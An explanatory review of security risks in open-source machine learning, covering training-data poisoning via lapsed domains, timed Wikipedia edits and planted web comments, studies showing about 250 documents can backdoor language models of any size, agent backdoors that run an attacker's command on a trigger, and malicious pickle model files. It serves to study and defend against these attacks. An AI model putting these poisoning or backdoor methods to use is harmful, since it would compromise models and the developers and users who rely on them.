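# Security of open-source machine learning against data poisoning and adversarial attacks

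## What open-source machine learning consists of and how it can be attacked

Open-source machine learning means building machine-learning systems from code, datasets and trained models that their makers publish for others to use. A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Few teams produce everything themselves. They take examples from the public web or from datasets that others have cleaned, run public training libraries such as PyTorch, and often start from weights that another organisation has trained. The open-source ML ecosystem consists of the public code, datasets and weights, the registries that distribute them, and the people who maintain them. Much of this material is shared on Hugging Face, a model hub where anyone with an account can publish. In *A Cartography of Open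 Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) put the hub's size at almost two million models and around 500,000 datasets.

Reuse on this scale saves money and lets outsiders study how models work, but a person who alters one component may affect everyone who builds on it. Whether this makes open development easier to attack than closed development depends on who can change each component and when. In closed development, the developer does not release the weights, data or training code.

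### From web page to finished application

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. It is a useful example because the team published almost every intermediate product. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' development from named datasets to downloadable weights.

Language models are trained on text that their developers did not write. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages, among the main sources of this training data. People filter and repackage the pages before a model is trained on them. In the first two stages of Apertus 1.5's training, 47.5% of the text came from a filtered web dataset under a Hugging Face team's account and 20.1% from one that EPFL researchers prepared. Another 1.7%, or roughly 37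 billion tokens (word fragments) for the 8-billion-parameter model, came from two legal collections under an account in one person's name.

Faults in such datasets can pass into the models trained on them. The Apertus team used an outside image dataset whose captions still contained fragments of the instructions for writing them. The model occasionally reproduced those instructions or applied the dataset's stock phrasing to unrelated pictures, and aggregate quality checks had missed the problem. The fault was accidental, but an attacker's text could enter the same way if it was added before the team converted the data to tokens, which it did before training. Later changes to the original files could not affect the model unless someone prepared the data again.

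The team released fourteen code repositories, including its modified copy of Megatron-LM, a public library for training large models. The training code also depends on general libraries that the whole field shares, such as PyTorch. A developer at Ai2, the American institute behind the Olmo models, told Linåker and colleagues that the institute had found a bug in how PyTorch shuffled numbers and had reported it to the maintainers. An error or a deliberate change in a shared library can affect many projects.

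After this initial training, the Apertus team trained the models further to follow instructions and to behave according to a published charter. It then uploaded the official weights to Hugging Face behind a gated download that records each user's agreement to the acceptable-use policy. The weights come with a chat template, which puts conversations into the format the model expects and inserts default instructions if the developer supplies none. Someone who edited the template could therefore alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

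Other people then convert the weights to new formats, compress them, retrain them on small specialised datasets (fine-tuning) and republish the results. Even a conversion done in good faith can change a model unnoticed. A script that the Apertus team used for its evaluations dropped one setting without warning, and the converted models scored worse than the originals. Finally, a company builds an application around some version of the model, and users type into the application.

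| Stage | Who can change it in an open project | Who can change it in a closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that a crawler collects | The same people, wherever the company trains on crawled pages |
| Prepared datasets | The accounts that publish them; the project's data team | Staff and contractors; outside publishers if the company reuses public datasets |
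| Training code | Project staff; maintainers of public libraries | Staff; the same maintainers, wherever the company uses those libraries |
| Official weights | Staff with write access to the project's hub account | Staff with access to internal storage |
| Copies and derivatives | Anyone who downloads the weights | Customers, within the limits of any fine-tuning service on offer |
| Packages and serving software | Anyone who repackages the model; library maintainers | Staff; library maintainers |
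| Application | Its developer; users supply the input | Its developer; users supply the input |

The two columns differ most in the row for copies and derivatives. They differ least at the two ends, where strangers write the web pages and supply the inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observed in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that traditional computer security isolates a system from the outside world, whereas people who build datasets invite the outside world in. Companies that keep their weights secret build datasets this way too.

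### Open code, weights, data and contribution

The word "open" covers at least four things, and a project can offer any of them without the others. Open code means others may read and reuse the programs that train or run a model. Open weights means they may download the trained parameters. Open data means they may obtain the examples the model learned from. Open contribution means people outside the organisation can propose changes and have them accepted into the official version.

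The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most publicly released models "open-weight" rather than open source, because their developers keep back the training code and datasets. Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, under a restrictive licence. BLOOM, a product of the volunteer BigScience workshop, has downloadable weights, data and code, but its licence also limits use. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released more than this with the model described in *Olmo 3*, publishing every training stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency, which they call the model flow. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data in place of the data itself in its definition of open-source AI, a choice that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness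 in AI* (2026) describes as still contested.

Open contribution is the rarest of the four, and it matters most for the argument about decentralised development. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They report that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration before release, and that in company-led projects the company keeps the final say over the official model. Outsiders contribute datasets, software, tests and derivatives. Exceptions include BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 contributors; EleutherAI, a grassroots group that develops models with its community; and Marin, a newer project that runs its model development through public code review, as a software project would. But EleutherAI's core team keeps the final say over its two main software libraries because so many people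 run them in production.

In ordinary open-source software, a contributor submits a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can read before merging it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that this cannot work for models with open weights alone, because nobody can confidently predict what a change will do without understanding the training data and experimenting with it. This also weakens the familiar argument that many eyes find all bugs, since outsiders can discover that a model misbehaves but can often only guess why.

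Publishing the data removes part of that obstacle, but repeating the training is still expensive. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Very few outsiders could repeat the run to check that the published weights came from the published data.

Outsiders can contribute datasets, libraries and derivative models much more freely than they can contribute to official weights. These contributions can still affect many models. The Beijing research institute BAAI published a dataset for instruction training, and within three months outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models.

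### What each attack changes, and when

A machine learning model is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights. An attacker can interfere with the training examples that determine θ, with θ itself, with x, or with the software that handles all three.

Data poisoning happens before or during training, and the attacker must control some of the training examples. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as two nested optimisation problems. The victim finds the weights θ′ that best fit a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong answer y′ to a target input t, that is, f(t, θ′) = y′. An untargeted version degrades the model's performance across many inputs.

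A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image or a particular word in a prompt. The model performs normally on clean inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The attacker must first plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive systems that require control of both training and test data. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or directly by editing the training code or the weights. NIST calls tampering with a model's parameters "model poisoning".

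Adversarial examples are used after training, when θ is fixed, and the attacker needs to control only the input. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x such that f(x + δ, θ) gives the wrong answer. In the classic formulation, the attacker searches for the smallest δ that moves the model's prediction to a chosen class. With language models, the attacker may add a string of characters to the end of a request to make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse.

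How hard this search is depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers and must either send many queries or prepare the input on a different model and hope it also works on the target. In the wider debate, "white-box" usually means having the weights, but NIST reserves the term for an attacker who also knows the training data. Under NIST's definition, a person who has downloaded Llama would count as "grey-box", while a person studying Olmo 3 comes close to "white-box".

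A supply-chain attack can happen at any stage. The attacker takes over or imitates a component that others trust and install, such as a library, a dataset or a model file, to harm the people who use it. The term refers to this method of delivery, and what is delivered may be a backdoored model or ordinary malware.

A model file can carry malicious code or poisoned weights, which do different kinds of damage. Some model files can execute code when opened, notably those in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Malicious code in such a file can steal passwords or install further software on the computer, while the model may still work normally. Poisoning instead changes how the model behaves. A scan for dangerous instructions may catch malicious code but will not detect poisoned weights, which are only numbers. NIST's taxonomy does not fully separate the two, because its account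 of model poisoning includes malicious code that a supplier adds to a model. They still need to be treated separately when counting incidents or choosing a defence.

Attacks can also be divided by whether they break ordinary rules of access, as in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by Microsoft and Harvard researchers. Supply-chain attacks, backdoors from a malicious provider and exploits of software dependencies break these rules, while poisoning and adversarial inputs do not, since the attacker submits data just as any legitimate user would. The catalogue's example of poisoning is Tay, a proprietary Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Ordinary users corrupted Tay by talking to it, so stricter passwords would not have prevented the attack.

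### The claim in premises

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, expect open-source models to pose a greater security and privacy risk than closed ones, although they believe that for large models the benefits of publication outweigh the drawbacks. A more specific form of the claim traces the extra risk to four features of open development:

1. Decentralised contribution: people who answer to no single organisation supply data, code and models, which gives an attacker more places to insert something harmful.
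2. Weak access control: it takes too little proof of identity or permission to publish a component or release a new version, so an attacker can replace or imitate a trusted one.
3. Lack of standards: components carry no common, checkable record of their origin and integrity, so users cannot tell an altered one from the original.
4. Unclear acceptable-use rules: users and security researchers do not know what the terms allow, so misuse meets little resistance and honest testing slows down.

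The comparison also needs a fifth premise, which its proponents usually leave unstated: closed systems lack these features, or have much less of them. When a closed company trains on the same web pages or installs the same libraries, the premise is false for that stage, even if the description of open systems is accurate.

Each of the first four premises joins a fact about open development to a cause, and the fact can hold without the cause. The fourth is an example. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use. If the allegation is right, the rule was clear enough and the problem was enforcement.

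Hintersdorf and colleagues actually argue that attackers benefit from public access to a model's architecture, weights and training procedure, a point that is not on the list. The same attacks remain possible to some extent without that knowledge, but they are harder. A project that vetted every contributor, signed every file and wrote a faultless policy would still give attackers white-box access by publishing its weights. Evidence about white-box attacks is therefore relevant to the overall comparison of open and closed models, but it cannot support any of the four premises.

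### Exposure, frequency, visibility and repair

"Less secure" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. One meaning is exposure, or what an attacker could do. Laboratory attacks and surveys of who has permission to change a component provide evidence of exposure. Goldblum and colleagues describe two methods, MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, that poisoned models trained through Google Cloud AutoML, a closed commercial service. This shows that the service was exposed, but not that criminals have ever attacked it.

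Frequency is how often attackers try in practice and how often they succeed. Measuring it requires counts of incidents and a denominator. Linåker and colleagues cite research in which 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, so a thousand malicious uploads that nobody installs may matter less than one compromised popular model. Goldblum and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, but this does not show how often poisoning happens.

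Differences in how easily outsiders can see attacks distort the incident counts. Any researcher can scan a public hub and publish a total, whereas attacks on a closed company's data or weights enter the record only if the company notices them and chooses, or is legally required, to disclose them. The list of open-source incidents would therefore be longer if open projects suffered more attacks, but also if they suffered the same number and outsiders could see more of them. Telling these apart requires evidence on how long known attacks ran before anyone noticed and who found them.

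The speed of a repair depends on how long developers take to fix a reported flaw and how long users take to adopt the fix. A closed provider can replace a faulty model on its own servers for all customers at once. Downloaded weights remain in place until each user replaces them, which is one reason the Apertus team uses its gated download to reach users with updates. Studies reviewed by Linåker and colleagues also found that maintenance of models on Hugging Face goes mostly into improving performance and much less into fixing bugs, and that users tend to move to newer models soon after a release.

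## Poisoning training data that anyone can write

If decentralised contribution makes machine learning easier to attack, the effect should be largest in training data, because most of it is written by strangers who need no account with the project and usually do not know it exists. An attacker has to get enough altered material into the dataset to change the model, and the change has to survive later training. For years, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the data and studied the effects on the model. Since 2023, several teams have measured how hard it is to get altered material into the dataset.

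### How outside material reaches a training set

Common Crawl, a web archive, follows links from page to page, stores what the servers return and publishes the results roughly once a month. Dataset builders then extract the main text of each page, keep the languages they want, discard pages that look low-quality and remove near-duplicates. This process produced FineWeb and most of Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

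Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers periodic snapshots instead. Training sets for code draw on public GitHub repositories, where anyone can open an account and upload files. Large image datasets often contain image addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each user of the list has to download the images separately, and whoever controls an address at that time decides what the user downloads from it.

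### Changed links and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit such lists. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new images from the old addresses, while the captions in the published list stay the same. The team looked up the domains in ten public datasets, priced those that had lapsed and worked out how much an attacker could buy. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, from 2021, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a face dataset from 2014. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had lapsed before it was published. On the day of its release in August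 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

This matters only if people still download from the old addresses. The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every image request with an error message and logged the requests. They found more than 800 dataset downloads in six months, using strict criteria for what counted as a real download.

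They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target image, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The model gave 60% of the targets the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second version, an image generator's safety filter flagged 90% of the harmless target images as unsafe.

The attack on Wikipedia depends on timing. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the bad text permanently. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, processing articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict, mostly to within 30 minutes, when a given article would be copied. Without editing any articles, they used the timing errors and 18 months of data on reverted edits to estimate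 that a well-timed malicious edit would enter the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, largely because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. Bans and rate limits would stop anyone from editing on that scale, so these figures are better read as the odds that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt.

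The team also checked whether anyone had already used the domain attack. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one domain that had a new owner and served different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check stops the attack, but it also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million were unchanged, so a strict check would discard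 more than half of the available images, many of which had probably just been resized or re-encoded. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version came without hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that editors could catch vandalism first. They estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to make corrections would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

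Reviewers of the paper objected that the domain attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked such checks. Publishing a list of addresses helps attackers by showing them which domains to buy, and a company that collects its own images in secret gives no such help. But a closed company that downloads LAION-400M without integrity checks takes the same risk as a university. The Wikipedia attack threatens open and closed developers equally, since everyone uses the same snapshots.

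### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This would make large models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

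The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

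Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to train a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training using perplexity, which is low for text that a language model rates as probable and very high for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger already indicated visibly broken text.

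The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable, even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model trained on the standard amount of data.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document has 1,000 tokens, 250 of them make up about 0.0001% of that total. The real documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the actual share was 0.00016%. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the attack would have needed 260 million tokens, or 260,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The new estimate is about a thousand times smaller, and the gap grows with the dataset.

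Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, teaching a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held when they fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 through its public interface. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

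The rule covers narrow behaviours tied to a trigger. Damage to a model's general quality seems to depend instead on the poisoned share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text approximately follows a power law in that share, so adding clean data reduces the damage. The experiments behind the rule also don't reach the scale of current models. Even the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 trained on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens in its first two stages, more than eight times the largest dataset in those experiments. The number of poisoned documents needed may stay near 250 at that scale, but this is an extrapolation.

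A backdoor also has to survive further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. After 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the Pythia backdoor had almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5, which the team had backdoored by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, so this test favoured the defence.

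Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic version in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only pretraining, the long first stage on general web text, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for a 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for a 4-billion model. With the other kind, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

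A poisoned share of 0.1% is large, but the 4-billion-parameter model still showed some effect at 0.0005%. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. So the effect of a very small amount of poisoned data can persist through clean training, at least weakly, even when the behaviour it teaches is more harmful than producing gibberish.

### Whether planted text survives collection

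Both teams placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. An attacker on the open web can only publish text and wait for a crawler to collect it. A filter may then remove the text, and a document that ends in hundreds of random tokens seems easy to catch.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poisoned text from comment sections reaches training data. Comment sections let an attacker add text to thousands of sites without owning any of them, much as propaganda campaigns use automated accounts. The paper's method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts outside text, that the text remains after the page is crawled and its main text extracted, and that the page passes the quality filters.

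The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with planted ones, about 37 words long on average, then ran the copies through the public filters for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real sites.

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
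| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 700 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 280 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 130 |

The overall probability of success is about 0.13% per page, so an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The other route they tested, advertisements, failed. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

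The estimate could be too high because it counts attempts on pages that have no comments, which a real attacker would skip. About 4% of comments survive once posted, so some 6,300 posted comments would be enough. The estimate could also be too low, because only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account, site owners delete spam, and the attacker cannot know which pages the next crawl will visit.

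A larger uncertainty is that nobody has shown 250 pages, each with a planted comment, would have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of poison, while a planted comment is a few dozen words on a page about something else.

Graf and colleagues did train models on text in the style of their comments, but this text was meant to make the models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and it had no trigger. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The trigger may explain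 the difference, because ordinary training data can easily shift a general preference but contains almost nothing that would affect a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried it, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and claims in ordinary sentences in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably have stopped the gibberish attack, but it protects much less against poison that reads like normal writing.

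### Deliberate poison in a public archive

By 2026 some people were trying to poison training data openly, as a protest. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of tools that opponents of AI had built and announced on Reddit. One of these, Poison Fountain, answers crawlers with text and code that contain deliberate mistakes. Others, such as Nepenthes, are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages.

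The researchers searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for eight public addresses that were supposed to serve such material. They found 564 different documents from three of the addresses, all run by the tools' own developers. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls that went into FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page. Its text was nonsense, including a passage about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence.

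The amounts are tiny, and the team trained no models on the material, so there is no evidence that it changed any model's behaviour. Still, Carlini and colleagues had found no deliberate poisoning three years earlier, and deliberately planted text has now reached a public training set. Tarpit pages, however, are meant more to waste crawlers' time than to influence models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well public filters catch Poison Fountain's output. Reviewers checked a sample of its code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the files, such as reversed logic or calls to functions that do not exist. The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, accepted 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Since StarCoder2's training data comes from repositories, someone would first have to upload the code there, but a tool already automates this.

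Results for text varied much more. One public pipeline kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and a third kept 50.8%. Even the low rates had little to do with the mistakes in the text. Most rejections came from a rule about how many words contain letters, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. In tests of three published poisoning attacks, the poisoned examples passed the filters at nearly the same rate as their clean counterparts. These filters check whether a page looks like good writing or working code, so they offer little protection against poison that looks like either.

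Defences based on where text comes from look more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to spot newly added text. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the addresses that opponents of AI themselves announce, and checking whether the functions in a piece of code exist. Neither team has measured how much poison these steps would stop. Common Crawl is harder to protect than a list of images because there is no trusted original to compare a web page with.

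### What publishing the data changes

Developers of closed models train on much of the same web, so most of this exposure has little to do with how a developer releases its models. Someone who plants a comment or edits an article cannot choose whether an open or a closed project collects it. A model with public weights and secret data, such as Llama, is about as exposed to this kind of attack as a fully closed one.

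Graf and colleagues point out that open data projects such as Olmo and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools, which an attacker could use to prepare text that gets through. They add that nobody has yet established how much this helps. In their own test, a language model revised planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the public filters, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters work on whole pages, so the wording of one comment may hardly matter.

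An attacker who controls the entire page has more to gain. After Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of one tarpit, 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed when paragraphs lacked punctuation at the end. Anyone can find rules like this punctuation requirement in FineWeb's published code.

Keeping the training recipe secret would not have stopped the strongest attacks. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or its later training. A closed developer may gain some protection from hiding its filters, but its main advantage over open-data projects is that it does not publish lists of web addresses that others could buy.

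Publishing training data also lets researchers look for poison in it. Carlini and colleagues could search for hijacked domains because the lists were public. Zhang and colleagues could match the page in FineWeb to a stored copy in Common Crawl and identify the second it was captured. They could not do the same for AI companies' own crawlers, because the companies do not publish what they fetch or keep. The same pages may also be in closed datasets, so finding one in FineWeb does not show that open datasets contain more poison than closed ones.

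Auditors still need to know where to look. Zhang and colleagues had a list of addresses because the people behind the tools had posted them on Reddit, which a criminal would not do. Searching for known poisoned text would not have found Poison Fountain's pages, because the service generates a new one for every request. A few hundred documents from an unknown source, written in normal prose, could go unnoticed in a public dataset of hundreds of millions.

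## Model files that run code when they are loaded

A malicious model file can do damage sooner than poisoned text, because its code runs as soon as the file loads. The attacker only needs a victim to download and load the file, and does not have to influence training.

### How loading a model can run code

In memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects that hold its weights and often its structure and settings. To share the model, a developer saves these objects to a file from which another computer can rebuild them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL*, the loading software follows these instructions in order. Some create simple values such as numbers, while others name a Python function and call it with arguments that are also in the file.

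Ordinary models need such calls, for example to read a block of weights and turn it into a usable object. But pickle puts almost no limit on which functions a file may name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands with the user's permissions. Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files, and security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. PyTorch still uses pickle because it is convenient and can store almost any Python object.

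Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, contains no instructions for the loader to run. A file consists of a header that labels the blocks of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader reads the weights and never calls a function named in the file. However, the file cannot store the model's structure, so the code that builds it has to come from somewhere else.

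For common designs, that code comes from a public library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. For a new design, the developers often put their own Python files in the model's repository, and users set an option called trust_remote_code so that the library will run them. These files can do anything that the user's other programs can do, so a repository can be unsafe even if its weights are stored in a safe format. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, has weights in safetensors but also a Python configuration file that runs when this option is set.

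Some other formats describe the model in JSON, a text format for data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) showed that this does not make loading safe either. It examined the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning library affiliated with Google, and Skops, a Hugging Face format for scikit-learn models. In both, the JSON names the Python objects that the loader should build, so security depends on how strictly the loader checks those names. By reviewing the source code manually, the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that let a file run arbitrary code. For example, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when a file used an older format. The maintainers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that, because "models are code", they should not rely on safe mode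 for this kind of protection.

### Unsafe, vulnerable and malicious files

Figures for how common the problem is range from more than half of all model files to one in several thousand, because researchers count different things. Some count files in unsafe formats, which allow code to run when a file is loaded, whatever a particular file does. Others count vulnerable code, which contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, or malicious files, which contain code that someone put there to attack the people who load them. Most pickle models are harmless, although their format is unsafe.

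The highest figure is for files in unsafe formats. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined 22,834 model files from 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and classed 59% of the files as unsafe. That share includes two formats, NumPy's and ONNX, that *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated as safe. Without these, the share is about 40%.

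Casey and colleagues also tested 10,528 unsafe files and got 96% of them to run code that the researchers had inserted themselves. For ONNX files, they had to run the inserted text in a separate step. The experiment confirms that an attacker could alter and republish most of these files, but not that 96% of the models on the hub were dangerous.

To find files that were already malicious, the same team loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Zhao and colleagues ran a detector for suspicious code for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Besides malicious models, they found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues published the most recent count in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). They loaded PyTorch and Keras files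 from repositories last updated in 2025, flagged 23 and confirmed by hand that all were malicious.

| Study | Checked | Malicious | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 models | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,000 models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 77,974 files | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |

These rates cannot show a trend because the samples and detectors differ. They are also minimum figures, since a detector may miss some cases. Casey and colleagues checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing their tool had missed, but the 2026 team inspected only the files its detector had flagged. The rates are also based on uploads and don't measure how often the files are downloaded.

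Of the 14 malicious files that Casey and colleagues found, nine opened a connection that gave an outsider a command line on the victim's computer. The other five only opened a web browser, listed the contents of a folder or printed a taunt, and probably came from people trying out the technique. Zhao and colleagues found more serious cases, including theft of passwords from browsers.

Automated warnings are far more common than confirmed attacks. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7 models for every 100 repositories, roughly a hundred times the 2026 rate of confirmed malicious files. Later tests of its scanner showed that some features that trigger warnings also occur in harmless models.

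Custom loading code can accompany weights in any format, so it needs a separate count. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, searched five platforms for repositories with such code. They found it in 1.7% of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, 3.2% of those on OpenCSG and 4.7% of those on ModelScope. The other two platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had only 42 repositories between them, all with custom code. In total, about 46,000 repositories had custom loading code. On Hugging Face, the number of new ones rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

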